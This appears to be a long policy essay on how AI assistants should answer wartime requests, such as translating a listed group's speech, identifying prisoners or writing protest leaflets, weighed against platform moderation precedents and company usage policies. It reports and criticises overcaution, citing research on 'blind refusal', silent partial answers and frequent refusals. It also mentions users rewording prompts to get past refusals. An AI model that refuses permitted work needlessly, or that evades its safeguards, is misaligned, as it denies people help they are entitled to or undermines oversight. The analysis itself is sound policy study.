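The resident's post might reach thousands of people, while the translation goes only to her. Reach is one of the Rabat factors, so this difference is a reason for the assistant to refuse less. She may publish the translation, but a platform can then judge it as a post. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 25 of 40 social media platforms explicitly ban AI-generated posts that are illegal or endanger the community, and that the general rules of the other 15 still apply to such posts. The platform's check is imperfect, as the Haifa video showed, and a text sent privately may escape it.

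A harder problem is that an assistant's only reader may be the person who acts on the answer, such as a fighter who asks for a route to the barracks. Reach helps estimate how many people a message might incite, but it is useless for judging instructions, which a single reader can carry out. For persuasive text, a company should consider the user's intended audience and how many people could make the same request. One sympathizer could use an assistant to improve a speech and produce it in twenty languages in an afternoon.

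### Records and inventions

An assistant's mistaken refusal is easier to repair than a platform's mistaken deletion. Deleting a video may destroy the only surviving copy, as happened with footage from Syria, while declining to summarize it leaves the file in place. Some extra caution is therefore more tolerable in an assistant.

But a record is of little use to people who cannot understand it, and many now rely on the assistant's version. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites research in which users of AI chatbots clicked through to sources 95.7% less often than users of traditional search. That figure concerns web publishers, not war footage, but it suggests that many people who get no summary of the speech will never look for the original. A court archive that preserves the video for ten years also won't help the resident's colleague, who needs the warning about the northern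 road today.

Generated material, such as a picture of the burning barracks, has no value as a record, whereas the posted video is evidence that the commander spoke. The main argument for leaving up real atrocity footage therefore doesn't apply to producing a synthetic version. This is a reason to refuse more often, though only for material that people could mistake for a record. An invented image can still make a political point. Fisher, Howard and Kira, whom Brown quotes, want platforms to apply the same rules to harmful content however it was made. Brown agrees but adds that convincing fakes used to be rare, which is why platforms are writing new rules for them, such as labeling requirements.

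The improved speech raises the same problem in words. Suppose the assistant adds a promise to spare all prisoners because it makes the appeal to soldiers more persuasive. If the resident circulates the text under the commander's name, a soldier might surrender because of a promise the commander never made. Platforms' rules on banned groups would treat the real speech and the invented one much the same, although the invented one could be more dangerous.

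### Asking what it is for

A reviewer has to guess why the resident shared her post. An assistant can ask its user, so it doesn't have to treat an unstated purpose as support, which is a reason to refuse less often. But it cannot check the answer, and a recruiter for the group can also claim to be a journalist.

Research on users does not solve this problem. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people requests paired with either an innocent or a malicious motive and collected 3,840 ratings of the replies. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, and people preferred full answers even when their assigned motive was malicious. The researchers conclude that companies should work on better refusals instead of trying to detect intent. That follows if the goal is user satisfaction, but the ratings do not measure safety, which depends on what a malicious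 user can do with the answer.

A more workable rule is to ask only when the reply would change what the assistant should write. The assistant doesn't need to ask the resident why she wants the translation, since a reporter, a worried relative and a historian would all need the same text. If she wants the speech improved, the assistant should know whether it is for a novel or for the group. Even then, it should consider how the text could be used if she were lying. A monologue by an invented commander in an invented war is much less useful to a recruiter than a polished call to join the real one.

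Asking the resident for her reasons can also harm her. Like Syrians under Assad, she may be safer if she leaves no record of them. If she mentions that the authorities have banned the speech, the assistant may refuse to help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade rules whether the rules are just, unjust or absurd.

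### What the help adds

A platform that hosts one more copy of a widely shared speech gives the group very little, but an assistant can produce something new, such as a translation into a language the group does not speak or a plan for the attack the commander has ordered. This is the best reason for an assistant to refuse some things that a platform would leave up.

It applies very unequally to the three requests. A summary is shorter and usually less stirring than the speech, so it adds almost nothing to the group's power. A translation could help the group recruit abroad, but a group that controls territory can probably find an English speaker or another translation tool easily. Foreign aid workers deciding whether to use the northern road may have no other source. Improving the speech mostly benefits whoever wants people to obey it. If the resident then asked where the barracks were weakest,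 an assistant that answered would be helping to plan an attack, and the request would have little to do with speech.

The Board's majority in the Syrian case asked what removing one user's copy would prevent. A company can likewise ask what withholding an assistant's answer would prevent, provided it compares the answer with what the user could have obtained without it. If the company instead refused everything a fighter might find useful, it would have to refuse maps, weather forecasts and first aid.

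### Partial answers

An assistant has more alternatives to refusing a request than a platform has to removing a post, which is a reason to refuse less often. It can translate a commander's speech and add a note on who the commander is. It can report that the speech threatens soldiers without repeating the slogans. If asked to improve the speech, it can instead explain which passages are meant to frighten soldiers and which are meant to reassure residents.

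Zheng and colleagues found that giving general information without usable detail reduced users' negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But the nine models they examined rarely answered this way unprompted, and the reward models they tested, which score answers during training, undervalued such answers.

However, their version of a partial answer is a poor model for wartime requests. They defined it as one that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that anything is missing. Viewers can see a warning screen, but someone relying on a summary that silently left out the northern road could be killed. The ratings measured how people felt about a reply, not what they might have lost by trusting it. An assistant that withholds part of the speech should therefore say so, and put its own comments outside the translation so that nobody attributes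 them to the commander.

### Rephrasing instead of appealing

If Meta removes the resident's post, she can appeal, though she may wait a long time for an answer. If an assistant refuses her request, she can reword it and try again within seconds. This makes wrongful refusals less harmful, which is a reason to tolerate more of them. At least one company has offered rewording as the remedy. On a help page that Gao and colleagues quote, the company behind the image tool DreamStudio told users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

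Rephrasing a request is a poor substitute for review. It may produce an answer, but it does not correct the rule or help the next person. It can also look like an attempt to get around the safeguards, and all 14 tools prohibited such attempts. An analysis of 130 Reddit threads about six of the tools found one user who had given up on an image generator for fear of setting off warnings and another who had waited five months to recover a banned account. Only five of the 14 tools clearly described an appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned restrictions on accounts, not blocked requests or outputs.

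Those policies are two years old, but more recent figures show the same emphasis. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful ones. About one appeal in ten succeeded, so the company evidently makes mistakes that review can correct. The resident could appeal if Anthropic banned her, but the figures do not cover people who were only refused a translation.

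European law has a similar gap. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict content or accounts, including the facts they relied on, the rule they applied and any use of automation. Article 20, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain free of charge and bars platforms from deciding complaints by software alone. But Article 20 covers decisions about information that users provide, and the resident provided her request, not the translation she failed to get.

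On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it remains open whether the chat function will ever be designated separately from search. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks, submit to audits and give researchers access to data. These duties could reveal a pattern of wrongful refusals, but they do not give the resident a way to appeal.

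Better explanations of refusals would help only up to a point. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 599 people rate answers from a system that sometimes declined because its information was insufficient or contradictory. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones. Explanations made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. Refusals on safety grounds may affect people differently, but a company whose assistant refuses too often probably can't make up for it with politer wording.

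What happens after a refusal matters too. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), based partly on 16 interviews about mental health support, describes five stages in how users experience refusal, from what they expect beforehand to how they cope afterwards. After a refusal, the resident might turn to the group's own channel for a translation and get its propaganda too.

Human review of every refusal would be impractical. Carozza and Nossel ask that users be able to object, get a reply and reach a person in cases of severe harm. A company could also let users flag wrongful refusals, have people review a sample of the flagged refusals from each war, and correct how the assistant handles all requests of the same kind. Gahntz suggested that companies might report how often they reject prompts and why, which would let outsiders see whether the corrections worked.

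### Which principles survive

| Principle from the platform cases | Does it carry over? | Applied to the commander's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Rules should be clear and public | Yes | The company should publish how its assistant treats listed groups' statements |
| A restriction should prevent some harm | Yes | Refusing a summary prevents almost none |
| Threats to soldiers differ from threats to civilians and prisoners | Yes | The translation should preserve exactly whom he threatens |
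| Wide reach increases the danger | With changes | Count the intended audience, and ignore reach when judging instructions |
| Intent matters | With changes | Consider what the text could do if the stated purpose is false |
| Use a milder measure before removal | With changes | Give a partial answer, but say what is missing |
| Users should get reasons and an appeal | With changes | Give notice of the refusal, and review classes of requests |
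| Footage of abuses deserves protection as a record | No, for generated material | An invented image or quotation records nothing |
| Nobody may pass on a listed group's words without comment | No | The resident needs to know what he said |

The ban on channeling does not carry over because it is meant to keep a listed group from reaching an audience, and the resident asking for a translation already has the group's speech and is trying to understand it. A model that applied the ban literally would have to add a condemnation to every translation or refuse to translate, and either would make it less useful to the people the speech puts in danger.

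Platforms also presume that a post stays up unless there is a good reason to remove it. An assistant should keep that presumption for the translation and the summary, because refusing them mainly keeps people from information. It has no comparable reason to presume that it should improve the speech. People can learn what the commander said without a more persuasive version of his call to arms, and a company can decline to write one without silencing him or the resident. The assistant should still help her analyze the speech or write a clearly fictional one for a novel.

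## Eight wartime requests to an AI assistant

The resident asked for a commander's speech to be translated, summarized and improved, and each request needed a different answer. A company has to write its rules before it receives such requests, and the leading companies' rules rarely mention war.

### The written rules in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a usage policy that binds the people who use their models and another document that describes how the models should behave. The two are linked in practice because many developers train their models partly to avoid answers that would break the usage policy, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

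OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks its instructions. Users and business customers cannot override a "root" rule, such as the ban on aiding violent extremism, but they can change many lower-ranking defaults. The October 2025 version also has "red lines" that name war crimes, genocide and torture. OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to these rules, though they mention small unspecified edits. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Model Spec as partly a target, so its models may not always follow it.

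In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment and warns that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". It also sets a few absolute limits, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar credits the document with making the company more transparent but notes that many parts are broad principles, not clear-cut rules. Such principles let a model adapt to unforeseen requests but make its answers harder for users to predict.

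OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The table compares both with the Model Spec.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's usage policies | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | No help with war crimes, torture or genocide | No use for "terrorism or violence" or for using weapons | No promoting "any act of violence" against people |
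| Extremist groups | No praise, endorsement or aid, but factual discussion is fine | No use for terrorism | No promotion and no "material support" |
| Graphic material | No extreme gore outside contexts such as news, history and art | No exposing minors to graphic violence | No glorifying or trivializing graphic violence |
| Personal identity | No private or sensitive information about people | No face databases without consent | No facial recognition to track people without consent |
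| Politics | Persuasion for a broad audience, but no manipulation of specific groups | No political campaigning or election interference | No deception or intimidation in elections |

Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons development and "battlefield management", and OpenAI's requires the company's approval for national security work. Neither policy mentions war by name or distinguishes a lawful attack on soldiers from murder. Both companies can make exceptions for governments, so a defence ministry may obtain help that they deny to its own country's citizens.

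xAI, which developed Grok, now publishes its rules under another name. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) aims to give users as much control as is lawful, responsible and "safe for humanity", but that aim alone does not settle what Grok should do with a photograph of a prisoner. Google's policy for generative AI, in its December 2024 version, bans facilitating violent extremism and inciting violence, with possible exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 were unusual in naming "warfare" among the prohibited uses.

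### Eight requests and the answers that fit them

The answers in the table are judgments based on the precedents and the written rules, not findings. No outside body issues rulings on what these assistants write, and a reader could weigh some cases differently.

| Request | Best response | A change that alters it |
|---|---|---|
| A poem cursing invading soldiers | Full help | The poem urges killing prisoners: refuse |
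| A translation of a listed group's announcement | Help with context | The user works for the group: refuse |
| A summary of torture testimony | Full help | The user asks whether to charge the suspect: partial help |
| The name of a captured soldier in a photograph | Refusal with a true reason | The user already knows the name and wants to trace him: full help |
| A recruitment leaflet for a listed group | Refusal with a true reason | The leaflet is for an army defending its country: usually help |
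| "News footage" of an invented strike | Partial help | The video is openly fictional: full help, with a mark |
| The location of troops near a town | Partial help | The user wants to know which building they sleep in: refuse |
| A leaflet against a war | Help with context | The leaflet needs invented casualty figures: leave them out |

### A poem cursing invading soldiers

A user in Kharkiv asks for a poem wishing death on the soldiers who are shelling the city. The nearest precedent is the Simonov ruling, in which the Oversight Board protected a post that quoted an old poem to warn of revenge. This request differs because the assistant would write new lines, and the user may sincerely want the soldiers to die.

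The assistant should write the poem. Soldiers attacking a city are lawful targets, and a private person's curse doesn't give an army orders or plans. The poem also has to be angry, because a gentler one would amount to a refusal.

Read literally, Anthropic's ban on promoting "any act of violence" could cover a line like "kill them at the river", but not a hope that enemy tanks sink in the mud. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business can allow depictions of violence in fiction, but the model should be careful with text that would incite violence. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that its ban does not cover literary expression about lawful combat.

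But if the user wants the poem to urge soldiers to shoot their prisoners, the assistant should refuse and explain that killing prisoners is a war crime. If the user wants the poem to curse "Russians" instead of "soldiers", it targets a nationality that includes children and opponents of the war. OpenAI bans language that dehumanizes protected groups, and the assistant could offer a poem about the army instead.

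By the same reasoning, a Russian user could get a poem cursing the Ukrainian soldiers defending Kharkiv. Many people would find this worse than a platform tolerating such a post, because the company's own product would have written the poem. The company could refuse to write for the aggressor, but it would then have to identify the aggressor in every war. One poem adds almost nothing to either side's strength, so equal treatment is easier to defend here than for anything of military use. An army that ordered ten thousand poems for a propaganda campaign would be a different case, and the company could detect it more easily from the account's activity than from any single poem.

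### A translation of a listed group's announcement

A resident pastes in an announcement that a listed group's fighters will enter the next town by evening. She is in a similar position to the Syrians who reposted rebel speeches, except that she wants to understand the text rather than spread it.

Under an OpenAI rule that closely fits this request, the assistant should translate or summarize text that the user supplies, even text it could not write itself, as long as it adds nothing harmful. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the material and that simpler tools could translate it. The assistant should therefore translate the whole announcement. In a separate note, it should identify the group and point out any date or time in the text, because "by evening" may refer to yesterday.

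The rule covers only what the user puts into the conversation. If the resident sends a link, the assistant may not use it to retrieve prohibited material, though it can still discuss the announcement factually. This prevents people from using an assistant to collect propaganda. But it also excludes someone who can open a page on her phone but cannot copy the text, even though OpenAI's reason for the exception applies to her as well.

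If the user says that she runs the group's media channel and needs an English version for it, the text to translate is the same, but the assistant would knowingly be working for the group. Anthropic's ban on "material support" would apply, and the US statute might too. The assistant should refuse and explain that it is refusing because of who the translation is for.

A press officer who doesn't mention the job will still get the translation, so this approach penalizes honesty and will rarely stop the group. The company could avoid that only by refusing every resident or by knowingly translating for the group, and both are worse.

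### A summary of torture testimony

An investigator uploads a survivor's long statement and asks for a summary of who did what, when and where. The Oversight Board protected this kind of documentation when it agreed with Meta that the graphic video from Sudan should be available. The Board also approved a warning screen for the public, but the investigator has chosen to read the statement and doesn't need one.

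The written rules favour full help. OpenAI's exception for text that users supply covers summaries, and Anthropic prohibits glorifying or trivializing torture, but an accurate account does neither. The assistant should keep the specific details, give a page number for each, and add no adjectives of its own. It should write "the witness says the officer gave the order" rather than "the officer gave the order", which would present an untested allegation as fact.

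The investigator might then ask whether there is enough evidence to charge the officer. Anthropic prohibits using its models to "make or suggest decisions" about prosecution, though it permits courts and law enforcement agencies to use them for legal research and analysis. The assistant could set out what a prosecutor has to prove for torture and list the passages in the statement relevant to each point, but it should leave the decision to the prosecutor. The distinction is small, since a well-organized list can make one decision look obvious, but a prosecutor can check a list against the statement more easily than they can check a verdict.

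The most serious objection is that the witness may never have agreed to let a technology company process her account. A leak could expose her to the people she accuses. The assistant's refusal would not protect her, because the file is already on the company's servers. The investigator has to protect her beforehand by removing names or using a model on the organization's own computers, though some of those models refuse more often.

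### Naming a captured soldier from a photograph

A user uploads a frame from a video that captors published and asks who the prisoner is. In the Armenian case, the Oversight Board let a video showing prisoners' faces stay up because it exposed abuse, but endorsed Meta's general ban on revealing prisoners' identities. An assistant that matched the face to a name would be identifying the prisoner itself, which goes further than hosting the video.

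Neither company's privacy rules mention prisoners of war, but both suggest that an assistant should refuse. OpenAI's models should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Anthropic prohibits using facial recognition to track people without their consent.

The assistant should explain that naming the man could endanger him or his family and that the match might be wrong. If the model can recognize faces, it should not pretend otherwise. It can still describe his uniform and visible injuries, and direct the user to the Red Cross, which traces prisoners and missing people.

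If the user already knows the soldier's name because he is her brother, the assistant should help her write to the Red Cross and describe what the video shows. It doesn't need proof that she is his sister, because the Red Cross can check that and the assistant has not revealed anything she didn't know.

Refusing to identify him can leave him in more danger. Captors may find it harder to kill a prisoner once outsiders know they are holding him, and some captors never report whom they hold. The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that a prisoner's vital interests can justify revealing his identity. But the assistant cannot tell a worried family from people who want to threaten one, and a false match could persuade the wrong parents that their son is alive.

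A better solution would be to give tracing organizations special access. Anthropic already adjusts its safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar program could let trained staff check a possible match before anyone contacts a family.

### A recruitment leaflet for a listed group

The Model Spec contains almost this exact request, for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join Islamic State. OpenAI's model should refuse, and adding a disclaimer would not make the pamphlet acceptable. The model can instead explain the techniques such pamphlets use, such as promising young people that they will belong. Meta also bans recruitment for every group on its list.

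The translation helped a resident understand existing material, whereas here the assistant would be creating a new leaflet to recruit fighters for the group. The assistant should give that as its reason for refusing. It should not say that US law forbids the leaflet unless it knows this to be true, because the material-support statute does not cover people who act independently of a group.

It is less clear which groups the rule covers. OpenAI refers to "extremist agendas that promote violence" and Anthropic to "violent extremism". This wording lets them avoid Meta's dependence on American designations, but users cannot tell how a model will classify rebels who attack only soldiers. The companies could publish their position on the main armed groups in each major war.

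Suppose a volunteer in Ukraine wants a leaflet inviting neighbours to join the local defence force. Joining is lawful and the leaflet is for a broad audience, so the assistant should help as long as the claims are true. If the defence ministry asked for the same leaflet, it might have to wait for permission, because OpenAI requires approval for national security uses.

A rule that favours national armies would be unfair to some rebels, because the assistant could write a recruitment leaflet for an army that bombs its own towns but not for rebels who spare civilians. Under a fairer rule, the assistant would refuse to write recruitment material for any force, including a national army, that courts or UN investigators have found to attack civilians systematically. The company would have to defend some unpopular decisions, and it would often have to act before investigators had reported.

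### "News footage" of a strike that never happened

A user asks a video generator for a thirty-second clip of a missile destroying a hospital in a named city, with a broadcaster's logo and the word "Live". The Oversight Board ordered a label for the fabricated Haifa video only after it had spread widely, but the company that runs a video generator can act before anyone sees the clip.

OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation. Anthropic bans misleading information about events and the impersonation of media outlets, with an exception for clearly disclosed fiction. A generator could depict the explosion without the logo or the word "Live", add a visible mark, and attach provenance data. It should tell the user that it left out the news graphics because they would make an invented attack look like real news.

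How the video is presented matters more than whether the strike happened. If a missile did hit the hospital but nobody filmed it, a generated video passed off as footage would still be false evidence, and once somebody exposed it, the attacker could use it to cast doubt on genuine pictures of the damage. If a director needs the scene for a film and the broadcaster and city are invented, the generator should make all of it, including the news graphics, and mark the file as AI-made.

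These limits may inconvenience honest film-makers more than anyone else, because a propagandist can add a logo in any editing program and crop out a visible mark. This objection is largely right about the logo, and it is a reason to rely more on invisible watermarks, which are harder to remove. But some pages publish fakes in bulk for money, and each manual step reduces their profit.

In the first days of a war, when fact-checkers cannot keep up, a company could go further and refuse all requests for realistic video of strikes on the cities involved. This would also stop artists and teachers from making such videos. The restriction would be defensible only if the company announced it and set an end date, as the Oversight Board asked Meta to do with its temporary measures.

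### The location of troops near a town

A resident asks where the soldiers near her town are. No platform ruling covers this directly. The Syrian decision comes closest, because the Board's majority valued posts that told civilians where the fighting was heading. But an exact answer could also help someone aim a shell, even if only one person reads it.

OpenAI promises ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". It says that when information can be used for good or harm, its models should give neutral facts and leave out details that would increase the danger. Anthropic bans monitoring people's locations without their consent and gives "battlefield management" as an example. Neither company explains what its assistant should tell a civilian near a front line.

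The assistant should report which towns and roads the fighting has reached, with the source and time of each report, and pass on official evacuation advice. It must also say that it cannot confirm any road is safe. It should not work out a unit's position from photographs or combine scattered posts into a map of targets.

If the resident asks which building the soldiers sleep in, the assistant should refuse. It might name the wrong building, civilians might live in the right one, and it cannot know who will use the answer. The resident would also be at risk, because a civilian who passes on a target for an attack can lose legal protection while doing so. The refusal is not meant to protect the soldiers, who are lawful targets.

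She may have a good reason for wanting such detail, however. If soldiers have moved into the school, she must not shelter there, and the assistant should repeat a published warning to stay away. An attacker could already read that warning, so repeating it adds little danger and might save her life. The assistant can mention positions that are already public, but it should not help find new ones.

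OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes cutting off users when the company detects that they may be planning violence. In a town under attack, a human reviewer should read the conversation before the company cuts off the user. A frightened resident and someone directing artillery can ask the same question, and the resident may depend on the assistant to find a way out.

### A leaflet against a war in a state that punishes criticism

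A user whose country has invaded a neighbour asks for a leaflet against the war, in a country where the law punishes criticism of the army. The closest evidence is the Oversight Board's test, in which models were more likely to refuse to write protest flyers about governments that enforce such laws. When a post breaks one country's law, Meta can restrict it in that country alone, but a model that has learned to avoid the subject may refuse users everywhere.

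OpenAI allows political persuasion aimed at a broad audience. Its usage policies ban political campaigning, but OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the leaflet should be acceptable. The policies also ban "demobilization activities", which presumably means discouraging people from voting, since the surrounding words concern elections. In a war, a reader or a poorly designed filter could take the phrase to mean urging soldiers to go home.

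In 2025 Anthropic replaced its blanket ban on political content with limits on deceptive and disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) dates the new policy 15 September. But another clause of the policy bans violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". Read literally, this would make a government's censorship law one of Anthropic's own rules, which is odd because Anthropic also forbids using its models to find content for governments to censor. Anthropic should exempt from this clause peaceful criticism that would be lawful under international human rights standards.

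The assistant should write a persuasive leaflet and add a short, separate warning that distributing it could lead to prosecution. If a law forces the company to withhold the leaflet, the assistant should name that law. OpenAI has committed to being more open when it significantly changes its models' behavior because of local laws.

The assistant should give partial help if the user wants the leaflet to include invented casualty figures. It should leave the figures out, say so, and offer published estimates with their sources.

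The request is harder to judge if the leaflet is aimed at conscripts aged 18 to 25 and appeals to their fear of dying. OpenAI would probably refuse, since one of its examples rules out posts that use economic anxieties to turn young British people against their government. But conscripts have especially good reason to fear this war, and telling them the truth about its dangers is not manipulation. The assistant should write an honest leaflet for them. OpenAI's rule would work better here if it prohibited deceiving or exploiting a group but allowed messages addressed to one.

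The leaflet's author could go to prison for it, which is a stronger objection to helping her than any risk to the company. She may underestimate the danger, and the company may keep a record of her request. But a refusal would not erase that record, and the model probably has less information about her local police than she does. If the company might have to hand such conversations to her government, it should warn her before she types the request.
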